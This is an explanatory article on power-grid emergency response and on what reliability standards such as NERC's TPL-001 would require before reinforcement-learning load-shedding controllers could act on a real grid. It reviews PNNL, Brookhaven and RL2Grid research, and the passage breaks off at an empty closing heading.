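# What grid reliability practice requires before a learned controller can act in an emergency

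## How a power grid responds to an emergency

An electric power grid is a network of generators, high-voltage transmission lines and local distribution lines that brings electricity to homes and businesses. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) defines a grid's reliability as its ability to deliver that electricity consistently and without interruption. Equipment on a grid fails often, such as when lightning strikes a line, a tree touches one, or a generator shuts down without warning. Automatic devices deal with most such failures before operators in the control room have read the first alarm, and the operators take over in the minutes that follow.

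Researchers have also trained neural networks to take emergency actions on simulated grids, mainly to choose which customers to disconnect so that the rest of the system keeps running. A control program that learns its behaviour through training, instead of following rules written by engineers, is called a learned controller. Whether one could become part of a grid's automatic defences depends on how those defences work and who is responsible for them.

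### Frequency, voltage and cascades

Grids store little electricity compared with what flows through them, so generators must produce power at the moment customers use it. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024) describes each of North America's four separate grids as essentially one large machine. The generators turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the current, which is 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz (Hz), in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. When customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow and frequency falls. The energy stored in the spinning turbines, which engineers call inertia, slows the fall and gives the grid a few seconds to respond.

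A large drop in frequency can damage turbines, so generators disconnect themselves to avoid harm. ERCOT's *Nodal Operating Guides* (2026), the rulebook of the company that runs most of the Texas grid, let a conventional generator disconnect without delay once frequency falls to 57.5 Hz. Each disconnection worsens the power shortage that lowered the frequency, so emergency measures have to work before frequency falls that far.

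Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a grid, but voltage varies by location. Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a line. Engineers usually state it "per unit" (p.u.), as a fraction of its normal value, so 0.9 p.u. means 90 percent. Grids maintain voltage with reactive power, the part of the power flow that does no useful work itself but sustains the electric and magnetic fields in motors, transformers and lines. Reactive power does not travel far, so a city that runs short must get more from nearby sources. If it cannot, voltage falls, and below a certain point it collapses uncontrollably. This can happen in one region while frequency across the whole grid still looks normal.

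A single failure can spread because power flows along every available path, and nobody can steer it down a chosen line. Suppose three identical lines bring 1,200 megawatts (MW) to a city, and each can carry 500 MW in an emergency. If lightning disables one, the other two carry 600 MW each, so they heat up, stretch and sag. One of them touches a tree and disconnects, and the last line then has to carry 1,200 MW, more than twice its limit. Meanwhile, the heavier flows use up reactive power, and the city's voltage drops. Engineers call this sequence, in which each loss causes the next, a cascade.

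The main defence against a cascade is the N-1 criterion, the rule that the grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. In the example, the rule would have capped the flow at 1,000 MW, the most that two surviving lines can carry. According to FERC, operators have at most 30 minutes after a loss to return the grid to a state where it could survive another. Until they do, a second failure can have far worse effects than the first. The blackout of August 14, 2003 began in Ohio and cascaded through eastern Canada, New York and New England.

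### Who runs the grid and who regulates it

In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces mandatory reliability standards, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve before they take effect. Transmission operators run the local high-voltage networks in real time, and balancing authorities match generation to demand. Reliability coordinators have the widest view and the highest authority, and can direct both. In Europe, national transmission system operators do most of this work under common EU rules, overseen by national regulators and the EU agency ACER. Regional coordination centres study wider areas but do not run the grid.

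### The layers of response

Several kinds of response stand between a first failure and a blackout, and they differ most of all in speed.

| Layer | Time scale | What it senses | What it does | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | About a tenth of a second | Current and voltage at one piece of equipment | Open circuit breakers to isolate a fault | The equipment owner's engineers |
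| Automatic load shedding | Under a second for frequency, often several seconds for voltage | Frequency or voltage below a fixed threshold | Disconnects set blocks of customers | Planning engineers choose the thresholds and utilities install the relays |
| Remedial action schemes | Usually under a second to several seconds | A set combination of conditions, such as the loss of two particular lines | Take a prearranged action, such as shutting down a generator | The scheme's owner, subject to outside review |
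| Automatic generation control | One to ten minutes | Frequency and power flows to neighbouring areas | Raises or lowers the output of generators | The balancing authority |
| Operators | Minutes to half an hour or more | Alarms, measurements and computer studies | Change generation, switch lines, order load shedding | Certified staff, following written procedures |

A protective relay acts on what it measures at its own line or transformer. It disconnects a faulty line even if the rest of the grid needs it. If the relay or its breaker fails, backup relays wait a set time and then disconnect a larger piece of the network.

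Each conventional generator also has a governor, which works much like cruise control in a car, feeding the turbine more energy when frequency falls. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021) places this response in the first 10 to 60 seconds and notes that it can stop the fall but will not bring frequency back to 60 Hz. Automatic generation control does that, using a central computer that calculates how far its area is from balance and signals generators to raise or lower their output. Most such systems collect measurements only every two to six seconds, and the generators then need time to adjust, so automatic generation control is far too slow to stop a voltage collapse.

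A remedial action scheme responds to dangers that planners have found in their studies. For instance, if losing two particular lines would make a power plant unstable, the scheme detects that loss and immediately shuts the plant down. Because the scheme affects much more than the faulty equipment, its owner needs outside review before switching it on.

Operators respond last. A major disturbance can set off hundreds or even thousands of alarms (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021, *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*). Operators must work out what has happened, talk to neighbouring control rooms and decide which of several urgent tasks to do first. A learned controller for emergencies would act well before they do, on the timescale at which load shedding and remedial action schemes now operate.

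### Load shedding by fixed thresholds

Load shedding means deliberately disconnecting some customers to keep power on for the rest. Under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) does so automatically when frequency stays below a set threshold. NERC's continent-wide standard, *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, treats it as a last resort. Planning coordinators, which study each area's future grid, must design a programme that holds frequency within set bounds in simulations where generation falls short of demand by up to 25 percent. Utilities then install the relays, and the coordinator must repeat the simulations at least once every five years.

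Under the Northeast regional edition of NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, a utility whose peak demand is 100 MW or more sheds about 7 percent of its load at each of four frequencies: 59.5, 59.3, 59.1 and 58.9 Hz. Each step takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time for the breaker to open. The utility sheds a further 2 to 3 percent if frequency stays below 59.5 Hz for ten seconds.

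If a part of the grid with 10,000 MW of demand separates from its neighbours and has only 8,500 MW of generation left, it is 1,500 MW short.

- At 59.5 Hz the relays cut 700 MW, leaving a shortage of 800 MW.
- At 59.3 Hz they cut another 700 MW, leaving a shortage of 100 MW.
- If the remaining generators have 100 MW to spare, their governors supply it and frequency recovers.
- If they do not, frequency may hang below 59.5 Hz, and after ten seconds the last relays cut about 250 MW more.

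In the last case the relays have cut 1,650 MW to cover a shortage of 1,500 MW. (The example ignores the slight drop in demand as motors slow.) The excess is modest, but it could be larger if frequency fell faster. Utilities in the Northeast time their relays for a fall of 0.2 Hz per second. At that rate, frequency takes a second to pass from one threshold to the next, so each step finishes before the next begins. Above roughly 0.7 Hz per second, frequency reaches the second threshold before the first breakers have opened, so the second step can start even when the first might have been enough.

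The percentages are also approximate, because engineers size the steps for the hour of peak demand. At other times, according to the rationale attached to the regional standard, the relays will shed only roughly the intended share. A relay can also respond to a false sign of an emergency. When a substation that supplies many motors loses power, the motors coast down and briefly generate a current of falling frequency, which is the same sign the relay uses to detect an emergency. To guard against this, engineers block the relay when the voltage is too low for the reading to be genuine.

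These settings change slowly. ERCOT's *Summary of Nodal Operating Guide Revisions* (2024) describes a short March 2024 revision that moved the Texas programme from three steps to five, each of 5 percent, and added a minimum delay of 0.1 seconds. The August 2026 edition of the rulebook still listed the old steps as in force and the new ones as due no earlier than October 1, 2026, more than two and a half years after the revision.

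In under-voltage load shedding (UVLS), a relay at a substation disconnects a block of customers if the voltage there stays below a threshold for a set time, and then another block if the voltage still has not recovered. Most research on learned controllers aims to replace this rule in one kind of event, fault-induced delayed voltage recovery, in which voltage stays far too low for several seconds after relays have cleared a fault. Stalled motors, especially in air conditioners, are the usual cause. One recovery standard common in this research requires voltage to reach 0.8 p.u. within 0.33 seconds of the fault's end, 0.9 p.u. within 0.5 seconds and 0.95 p.u. within 1.5 seconds.

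Critics find the fixed rule crude. Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems*, grant that the relays are fast but object that they cut more load than necessary because they do not communicate between substations. If two neighbouring substations are both at 0.85 p.u., cutting 50 MW at one might raise the voltage at both, but the two timers run out together and both relays cut load. *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that some of the load shed may be essential. Zhang, Yue and Wang (2021), in *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that engineers choose the thresholds in advance from typical conditions and that a relay cannot anticipate how the voltage will change.

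Zhang and colleagues simulated 2,000 emergencies on a small test grid. Conventional relays kept 81 percent of the controllable load connected on average, but voltage met the recovery standard in fewer than 1 percent of cases. The learned controller kept 89 percent connected and met the standard in 98 percent of cases. An advantage for the learned controller is plausible, but its size is somewhat suspect because the simulated relays shed load at every controlled substation whenever voltage fell too low, a blunter rule than a utility might design for its own network. The relays also had to wait before acting, which made it hard to meet a standard measured in tenths of a second.

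Because each relay acts without messages from elsewhere, it keeps working when the communication network fails, and a wrong setting in one relay affects only one block of customers. Critics of the relays' isolation mention these advantages less than its drawbacks.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. A policy is a function, here a neural network, that takes in measurements such as voltages and outputs actions such as cutting 10 percent of the load at a certain substation. A half-trained policy is too risky to run on a live grid, so it practises in a simulator, a program that calculates how voltages and generator speeds change after a fault. In each simulated emergency, called an episode, a fault occurs, the policy acts at each time step, and the run ends some seconds later. At every step the program also computes a reward, a number that the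 designers define so that better outcomes score higher. Vu and colleagues, for example, subtract points for voltage below the recovery standard and for load cut. Over many episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the expected total reward. What the policy does in an emergency therefore depends on the faults in the simulator and on how the designers defined the reward.

A utility's under-frequency programme in the Northeast fits in a table of five rows, and an engineer can use it with the arithmetic above to work out roughly what the relays will do in a given shortage. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained for the smaller of their two test grids has nearly 10,000 adjustable numbers, judging by the size of its layers, and nobody can tell from them how it will respond to an unfamiliar fault. If deployed, it would cut off customers within seconds, before an operator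 could weigh the decision. What must developers show before a trained policy joins the automatic layers?

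## How learned emergency controllers work and what simulations have shown

Much of the research on learned load shedding builds on a controller from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory. In *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) trained the controller to prevent the delayed voltage recovery that stalled air conditioners cause after a fault.

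### What the controller measures and what it can do

The test grid has 39 buses. A bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect, roughly a substation. At three of the buses, air conditioners make up half the load, and the controller can cut load only there. Every tenth of a second it receives 11 numbers: eight voltages, measured at and next to four buses, and the fraction of load still connected at each of the three buses where it can cut load. One reading cannot show whether voltage is rising or falling, so the controller feeds the last ten readings, 110 numbers in all, to its neural network.

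At each of the three buses, the controller then either does nothing or cuts 20 percent of the pre-fault load, which gives eight possible combinations. Later versions can cut any amount from 0 to 20 percent per bus per step. At ten steps a second, such a controller could disconnect all the load at a bus within half a second.

The measurements don't include frequency, line flows or any information about who the customers are, so the controller treats a hospital like any other load unless the utility excludes it from the controllable load.

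### The recovery standard and the reward

The PNNL controllers are trained to meet a recovery standard common in this research, in which the lowest acceptable voltage rises in steps. Zhang and colleagues use the same standard and cite 2009 planning criteria for the US utility company Exelon as its source.

| Time since the fault ended | Lowest acceptable voltage |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.33 seconds | 0.70 p.u. |
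| 0.33 to 0.5 seconds | 0.80 p.u. |
| 0.5 to 1.5 seconds | 0.90 p.u. |
| After 1.5 seconds | 0.95 p.u. |

At every step, the training program turns this standard into a score:

reward = −260 × (total voltage shortfall) − 150 × (load cut) − 3 × (invalid actions)

The shortfall is how far each monitored voltage is below the standard at that moment, or zero if it is above. Invalid actions include ordering a load cut at a bus that has no load left. Once four seconds have passed since the fault, a fixed penalty of −1,000 replaces the whole formula if any voltage is below 0.95 p.u.

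Suppose half a second has passed, so the standard now requires 0.90 p.u., and the four monitored voltages are 0.84, 0.86, 0.88 and 0.93. Suppose also that one unit of load is 100 MW, a common base in grid studies, and that the controller cuts 50 MW.

- The shortfalls are 0.06, 0.04, 0.02 and 0, or 0.12 in total. Multiplied by 260, they cost 31.2 points.
- The cut is 0.5 units. Multiplied by 150, it costs 75 points.
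- The reward for this step is −106.2. Without the cut it would have been −31.2.

The cut is worthwhile only if it improves later rewards. If it lifts each of the three low voltages by 0.01 p.u., it raises the reward by 0.03 × 260 = 7.8 points per step, or 78 points over the next second. That is 3 points more than the penalty for the cut, so a well-trained controller would disconnect those customers. If the designers had set the weight on load at 300, the penalty for the same cut would be 150 points. Based on rewards over that second alone, the controller would then leave the customers connected and the voltage low.

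Huang and colleagues chose their weights by applying random actions in the simulator to find a rough range, then training controllers with several combinations and keeping the best performer. That is reasonable for an experiment, but on a real grid the ratio of 260 to 150 would determine how many customers lose power for a given gain in voltage, and a utility would have to justify it to its regulator and customers.

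Justin and Paternain (2024), in *Data-driven Under Frequency Load Shedding Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested how the weight on a reward for reaching a safe state affects load-shedding controllers. On a 68-bus grid, they trained controllers to cut load until frequency would stay between 59.5 and 60.5 Hz after every fault on a list. With no reward for reaching that state, the controllers made 56 percent of unsafe cases safe. A weight of 1 raised the figure to 77 percent and a weight of 20 raised it to 92 percent, but at 20 the controllers cut about twice as much load as at zero.

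A less obvious weakness of the PNNL reward is that its fixed penalty starts late. The standard requires 0.95 p.u. after 1.5 seconds, but the −1,000 penalty applies only after four. Between those times, the reward deducts 2.6 points per step for a bus stuck at 0.94 p.u., or 65 points over the 2.5 seconds, while it deducts 75 points for cutting 50 MW. A controller that maximised this reward perfectly could therefore leave the bus in breach of the standard to avoid cutting load, provided voltage recovered by four seconds.

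Vu and colleagues saw breaches like this in 2020, though incomplete training might also explain them. They trained a similar controller on longer faults and then simulated one of the training faults, a 0.15-second short circuit at bus 4. Three buses failed to reach 0.90 p.u. in time, and two of them also missed the deadline for 0.95 p.u. The team trained a second controller with an extra safety penalty, whose weight doubled whenever a training run broke the standard. It brought all four monitored buses back in time and also performed better on an unfamiliar fault. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* (2021), Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues added a version with a "barrier" term in the reward, which they argue keeps voltage within bounds almost surely.

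The basic reward also does not penalise voltage that is too high, although cutting a lot of load at once can cause it. The 2020 safety penalty includes a voltage ceiling, but it is 1.5 p.u., or 50% above normal voltage.

### Training on simulated faults

Each training run starts from a healthy grid. After one second, a short circuit occurs at one of three buses and lasts 0, 0.05 or 0.08 seconds. A duration of zero means no fault, so that the controller also learns not to act when the grid is healthy. The nine training scenarios therefore contain only six faults.

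The 2019 controller learned by deep Q-learning. Its network produces eight numbers, one for each combination of cuts, and each number estimates the total reward still to come if the controller makes that choice now. Suppose the estimate for one choice is −400. The controller makes that choice and scores −106 for the step, and the network's highest estimate from the new situation is −250. These add up to −356, so the training algorithm adjusts the network to move its estimate from −400 towards −356. Early in training the controller mostly chooses at random, and later it mostly makes the choice with the highest estimate. Training took 1.2 million steps and 21 hours on one workstation.

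*Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Load Shedding for Emergency Voltage Control* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) replaced this method with a parallel random search. The program makes 16 random changes to the numbers inside the network, tries each change and its opposite on all nine scenarios, and then shifts the network towards the changes that scored best. Because the trials are independent, hundreds of processors can run them at once. Even on nine processor cores, training took only 5.5 hours.

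The team wanted training to be fast partly so that a utility could retrain its controller hours before it might be needed, for instance in a hurricane. That would be a sharp break with current practice. The new relay settings in Texas have taken years to take effect, whereas a controller retrained overnight would go into service before anyone had reviewed that version, unless the review became equally fast.

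### Results from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory

The 2019 team tested its controller on 960 scenarios, which combined four load levels, 30 fault locations, four fault durations and two versions of the air-conditioner model. The grid needed load shedding in 462 of them. The team compared the controller with conventional relays and with model-predictive control, which uses a computer model of the grid to recalculate the best sequence of cuts at each step.

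| Compared with | Scenarios | Learned controller scored higher in |
|---|---|---|
| Under-voltage relays | 462 | 92 percent |
| Model-predictive control, accurate motor model | 229 | 57 percent |
| Model-predictive control, motor settings 10 percent off | 233 | 91 percent |

The last row is decent evidence that the learned controller tolerates a modest error in one part of the model. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the method being "model-free", meaning that the controller does not use a model while it runs. The term can mislead, because the controller still learned everything from a simulator, which is itself a model. When the model was accurate, the two methods performed almost equally well, and the learned controller's main advantage was speed. Huang and colleagues reported in 2020 that their newer version matched model-predictive control while deciding about a hundred times faster,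 which matters when an action is due within half a second.

All three rows report reward, which the controller was trained to maximise and the relays do not use. The relays still scored higher in about 36 of the 462 scenarios, and an engineer would want to know what those scenarios had in common. A summary by PNNL (2019) gives results in more familiar terms. In a test environment, 20 to 65 percent fewer customers were affected, and recovery was 16 percent faster on average.

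In 2020 simulations of 120 faults, the random-search controller scored higher than the relays in every case that required load shedding. After a 0.08-second fault at bus 3, for example, it restored voltage on time while cutting about 100 MW less load than the relays, which did not meet the standard.

The relay settings explain part of that result. The simulated relays cut 20 percent of the load at each of three stages: after 0.33 seconds below 0.70 p.u., after 0.5 seconds below 0.80 and after 1.5 seconds below 0.90. If voltage settles at 0.85, only the last stage responds, and by about that time the standard already requires 0.95. If it settles at 0.92, no stage responds and the voltage stays below the standard. Relays with these settings were bound to fail the standard in many cases, however good the learned controller was. In a fairer test, a protection engineer would first tune the relays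 to the same standard.

The team also moved to a 300-bus grid with 46 controllable buses, which it described as the largest in any such study at the time. Later work from the laboratory mostly aimed to handle new operating conditions and shorten training. In *Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control* (2022), Huang, Chen and colleagues trained policies that adapt quickly to unfamiliar operating conditions. Du and Huang (2022) added a trained filter that rules out unnecessary cuts. *Efficient Learning of Power Grid Voltage Control Strategies* (2024) replaced the simulator with a neural network that imitates it. This saves time, but the controller then learns from an approximation of the simulator, which is itself an approximation of the grid.

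Part of this research belonged to HADREC (High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control), a project funded by ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research. Cassiadoro and colleagues, writing in 2021 while the project was under way, listed it among virtual assistants for operators, although its name suggests a controller that acts by itself. PNNL's 2019 summary also referred to decision support. No operator can weigh advice that changes every tenth of a second, so an advisory version would have to work quite differently from the controllers in the experiments.

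Cassiadoro and colleagues also observed that most machine-learning techniques proposed for power systems had never been used in practice. The reasons they listed included too little testing on large grids and changing layouts, and a shortage of realistic data on rare events.

### Brookhaven's controller

At Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, Zhang and colleagues tried to design a reward without weights. When voltage falls short of the standard, the reward is minus the total shortfall. When voltage meets the standard, the reward is the percentage of load still connected. Within any one step, meeting the standard always earns a higher reward than missing it, because the percentage is never negative and minus the shortfall always is. The team also gave the training program past relay actions so that it did not start learning from random guesses.

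On the larger of the two test grids, which has 68 buses, the learned controller met the standard in 89 percent of emergencies and kept an average of 94 percent of the controllable load connected. The relays kept 86 percent connected and never met the standard. The learned controller still missed the standard in 217 of 2,000 emergencies, compared with 32 on the smaller grid. Real grids have thousands of buses, and results from two test grids are not enough to tell whether the failure rate would keep rising with grid size.

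As printed, the paper's formula for success oddly counts a run as a failure only if every monitored voltage is too low the whole time. The relays' near-total failure suggests that the program applied a stricter test, but anyone repeating the work would need to check.

The PNNL and Brookhaven experiments indicate that, in simulation, a controller using measurements from several substations at once can often restore voltage faster than fixed relays while cutting less load. How much less is uncertain, because the relays were a weak baseline. The experiments provide little evidence about how such a controller would behave on a damaged grid. In PNNL's 39-bus tests, each short circuit clears by itself, with every line still in service. On a real grid, relays usually end a fault by disconnecting equipment, and the grid has to recover without it.

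### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers focus more on conditions that a policy did not encounter in training, and several cover problems other than load shedding. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) freezes a trained policy and tests it on load data with larger errors than it had in training. The paper also uses a statistical method to correct noisy load readings before they reach the controller. A conventional controller with a simple hand-written rule kept the simulated grid running substantially longer when it received the corrected readings.

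*Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) tests its policies on 500 unseen load patterns. The policies adjust generator output and voltage settings, and they learned to damp oscillations mainly through voltage, which operators also prefer. *Wide-Area Feedback Control for Renewables-Heavy Power Systems* (2025) compares a learned controller with one that engineers derived mathematically from the grid's equations. Both damped the oscillations effectively. A reviewer can check the mathematics of a derived controller, so where one works, a learned controller would need some other advantage to justify its use.

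*Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to cascading failures, using a map of which failures tend to lead to which others. *PowerZooJax* (2026) provides a shared set of test problems. Its voltage task counts limit violations separately from the reward, so savings elsewhere cannot mask them. But the task advances in half-hour steps, while a fault-induced voltage emergency usually lasts 5 to 30 seconds.

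### RL2Grid and slower decisions

The same difference in speed applies to *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark developed with staff from the French operator RTE, the German operator 50Hertz and Britain's National Grid ESO. The controller must keep a simulated grid running for a month, in five-minute steps, while demand changes and lines go out for maintenance. In the harder versions, lines also fail at random. The grids have 14, 36 or 118 substations.

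The task in *RL2Grid* is to manage congestion, meaning lines that carry too much power. The controller can switch connections inside substations to redirect the flow, or it can change the output of generators. An overloaded line disconnects only if the overload lasts more than two steps, so the controller has minutes to act. A PNNL-type load-shedding controller would make 3,000 decisions in a single step of this benchmark, and a voltage collapse could begin and end within that step. Performance on *RL2Grid* therefore does not establish whether a controller is suitable for emergencies measured in seconds.

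Marchesini and colleagues report the survival rate, the share of the month that passes before the grid fails to meet demand or breaks into pieces. These are the rates for one widely used training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, on the easiest level of each grid:

| Grid | Switching, policy alone | Switching, with the better of two hand-written rules | Changing generator output |
|---|---|---|---|
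| 14 substations | 74 percent | 99 percent | 17 percent |
| 36 substations, with random failures | 6 percent | 29 percent | 8 percent |
| 118 substations, maintenance only | 7 percent | 18 percent | 18 percent |
| 118 substations, with random failures and batteries | 4 percent | 28 percent | 25 percent |

One of the hand-written rules tells the controller to do nothing while every line is below 95 percent of its capacity. The other also restores the original connections once the danger has passed, as operators usually do. On the 36-substation grid, these rules helped more than any change of algorithm, but even the best combination lasted only about nine days. The team used ready-made algorithms and stopped training after 48 hours, so specialised methods might do considerably better.

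The versions with safety constraints did worse. One forbids unmet demand and isolated pieces of grid, and the other limits total line overloading. The training algorithm adds a penalty that grows as long as the policy breaks the constraint. Even on the 14-substation grid, the resulting policies ran the grid poorly and still broke the limits often. Their overloads were more severe than those of policies trained without any constraint, probably because the added penalties made it too hard to learn the basic task. Constrained training may still work in other cases, since this was one algorithm on one small grid, but the result shows that writing a safety limit into the training does not guarantee that the finished policy will respect it.

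The benchmark also leaves out the most basic test in grid planning, which is to check the failure of each component on its own. It removes lines at random, so a policy can finish a simulated month without facing the one failure it cannot handle. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future versions either test every such failure or search for the ones the policy is most likely to mishandle.

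## Contingency studies: the events a controller must be shown to survive

A contingency study tests whether a grid can lose equipment and keep running. A planner removes a line or a generator from a computer model of the grid and calculates whether the rest stays within its limits. The planner then puts the equipment back, removes the next item on the list and runs the model again. Each event is judged separately, so a good result on one cannot make up for a failure on another. Experiments with learned controllers mostly report averages, which are of little use for this purpose.

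### The events on the list

In North America, the list of events comes from NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, which engineers call TPL-001. Planners must assess their part of the grid against this standard every year. It sorts events into eight categories, from P0, in which nothing fails, to P7.

| Category | What fails | May the plan rely on cutting off customers? |
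|---|---|---|
| P0 | Nothing | No |
| P1 | One generator, line, transformer or similar element | No, with a narrow exception |
| P2 | A line opens without a fault | No, with the same exception |
| P2 | A fault hits a busbar (the conductor that joins lines in a substation) or the inside of a breaker | Only at 300 kilovolts (kV) or below |
| P3 | A generator, then another element after operators have adjusted the grid | No, with the same exception |
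| P4 | A fault occurs and a breaker sticks | Only at 300 kV or below |
| P5 | A fault occurs and a protection component without a backup fails | Only at 300 kV or below |
| P6 | A line or transformer, then another after operators have adjusted the grid | Yes |
| P7 | Two lines on the same towers, or both poles of a direct-current line | Yes |

The last column concerns customers whom an operator or an automatic scheme disconnects to save the rest of the grid. Customers who lose power because the failed line was their only supply do not count. (If the faulty or stuck breaker is one that joins two busbars, the plan may rely on cutting off customers at any voltage.)

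P1 is the basic form of the N-1 criterion. P3 and P6 test N-1-1, in which operators have time after one loss to prepare for a second.

In every category from P1 to P7, the grid must remain stable, without a cascade or an uncontrolled break-up. Equipment must stay within its ratings, oscillations must die away fast enough, and voltage must recover within limits that the planners set. Those limits must include a minimum voltage and the longest time that voltage may stay below it, as in the stepped recovery standard in the PNNL experiments. No generator may fall out of step with the others after a P1 event, but one may do so after a more severe event if the resulting swings do not disconnect other parts of the transmission network.

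Beyond P7, NERC lists extreme events, such as the loss of a whole substation, the loss of a gas pipeline that supplies many power stations, or two losses so close together that operators have no time to adjust. Planners must simulate the worst of these, but the grid is not required to withstand them. If the simulation shows a cascade, they must evaluate ways to make it less likely or less harmful.

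These rules leave a learned load-shedding controller a narrower role than the research suggests. In PNNL's training scenarios, a short circuit clears by itself and no equipment is lost, which is milder than P1. If a real grid had to cut off customers to recover from such a fault, its planners would normally have to strengthen the grid. The exception for single losses allows a US utility to plan on cutting at most 75 MW. In one PNNL test, the amounts cut by the relays and by the learned controller differed by about 100 MW, which is already more than that limit. Planners could rely on such a controller mainly in P6 and P7, after some failures at lower voltages, and in extreme events, but the experiments cover these events least.

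Even under the 75 MW exception, the utility must hold open meetings and disclose where it would cut load, how many customers it would affect and of what type, and how often and for how long. It must also explain the effect on the community's health and safety and say why it rejected the alternatives. Because a learned controller, unlike a fixed scheme, chooses where to cut load and how much during the emergency, the utility would first have to run it through every relevant event and tabulate the results.

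### Operating limits

Planners study the grid years ahead, and operators apply the same reasoning to today's grid. Most equipment has at least two ratings, one for the load it can carry indefinitely and a higher one for the load it can carry for a limited time.

In the earlier example of a city with three identical lines, the N-1 criterion caps the flow at 1,000 MW. Suppose each line can carry 400 MW indefinitely and 500 MW for 30 minutes, and one fails while the flow is at the cap.

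- To get the other two lines back to their long-term rating, operators must reduce the total to 800 MW.
- To be ready for a second failure, which they must also achieve within 30 minutes, they must reduce it to 500 MW, the most that the last line could carry.

Operators therefore have half an hour to halve the flow, by starting generators in the city or, if that is not enough, by cutting off customers. Under TPL-001, planners may likewise count on an adjustment only if operators could complete it within the time the equipment's ratings allow.

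Operators might want to raise the limit if they had a fast controller. If it could cut 200 MW of load in the city within a second of a line failing, they could let 1,200 MW flow in, because the two remaining lines would then carry 500 MW each. The city would gain 200 MW of cheap imports every day, but the grid would survive the loss of a line only if the controller worked. Planners already raise some limits this way with automatic schemes that shut down generators, but the 75 MW cap on load shedding would rule out the 200 MW cut in this example.

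### Putting a neural policy into the study

TPL-001 requires planners to simulate what automatic equipment will do before any operator intervenes. If low voltage would make a generator disconnect, the model must disconnect it. If a breaker would automatically reclose while the fault remains, the model must include the second disturbance. A learned controller would have to run inside the same simulation.

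To model an under-voltage relay, the planner enters a threshold, a delay and the amount of load to shed. To model a PNNL-type controller, the planner needs the trained network and an exact copy of everything around it, including how it stores its last ten readings, how long readings take to arrive and what it does when one is missing. If the real measurements arrive a tenth of a second later than the simulated ones, the controller is a full step behind.

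Planning software comes with a library of standard models, which usually doesn't include neural networks. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) approved a data standard that also allows user-defined models, and a learned controller would probably enter the study as one of these. Neighbouring planners might need a copy of the model too, since each must consider failures on adjacent grids that could affect its own.

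Choosing which events to simulate is harder. Under TPL-001, planners list the events they expect to be most severe and record their reasons, rather than simulating every possible combination. An engineer can usually rank events by physics. For example, losing a heavily loaded line near a city is worse than losing a lightly loaded one far away. But a neural policy could handle the severe event well and still cut off a town after the mild one, because the mild one produced a pattern of voltages unlike those it was trained on. Planners would therefore have much less reason to skip mild events when their model includes such a policy.

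Operating conditions pose the same difficulty. A relay that acts when voltage stays at 0.80 p.u. will also act when it stays at 0.75, so a test at 0.80 is evidence about 0.75. A neural network that acts at 0.80 might not act at 0.75 unless its designers build in that guarantee. Stability studies need at least a peak case and an off-peak case, each with a variant that stresses an assumption such as the level of demand. Those four cases may be enough for relays, but they are very few for a policy that takes 110 numbers as input.

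Planners also have to check how the learned controller interacts with other automatic schemes, because a test of the controller alone would miss conflicts between them. Suppose an under-frequency relay scheme is set to cut 700 MW at its first step, and the controller has just disconnected 200 MW of that load to raise the voltage. If frequency then falls, the first step removes only 500 MW. The controller might also cut load to restore the voltage just as the under-voltage relays time out, so that both cut load for the same problem.

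Retraining the controller would mean repeating these studies. Planners may reuse a study if it is no more than five years old and nothing material has changed on the grid, but a new version of a controller that can disconnect whole districts looks like a material change.

### What 99.9 percent leaves out

The largest grid in the *RL2Grid* benchmark has 186 lines, which is small compared with a real regional network. It has 186 possible single-line outages and 17,205 possible pairs of outages (186 × 185 ÷ 2). A policy that keeps the grid within its limits after 99.9 percent of those pairs fails after about 17 of them.

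An average score does not show which 17 pairs the policy failed. They may be pairs of distant lines that will almost never fail together, or the pairs on the grid most likely to fail together. Suppose 20 of the pairs share towers, so one storm or fallen tower can disable both lines. If all 17 failures were among those 20, the policy would still score 99.9 percent overall but fail 85 percent of the double-line events in P7.

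A planner has to name the failures and deal with each one. TPL-001 requires a corrective action plan, which might add a line, change a protection scheme or set an operating procedure. With a learned controller, the plan might also require operators to switch it off whenever one line of a dangerous pair is out for maintenance. To write that instruction, the planner needs to know which pairs are dangerous, not just the percentage of contingencies the controller survives.

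Computing time is not the main obstacle to testing a learned controller against every single and double outage on a network of this size. There are 17,391 such events, which take 69,564 simulations to run under four operating conditions. If each simulation took a minute on one processor core, a hundred cores would finish in under 12 hours. Testing different fault locations and types would multiply the work, and so would testing both orders of the two losses in P6, since operators adjust the grid in between. Triple outages would add more than a million possible events. But a developer who wants a policy to be used to protect the grid could test every pair, which published experiments with learned controllers have seldom tried.

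### The blackout that the model did not reproduce

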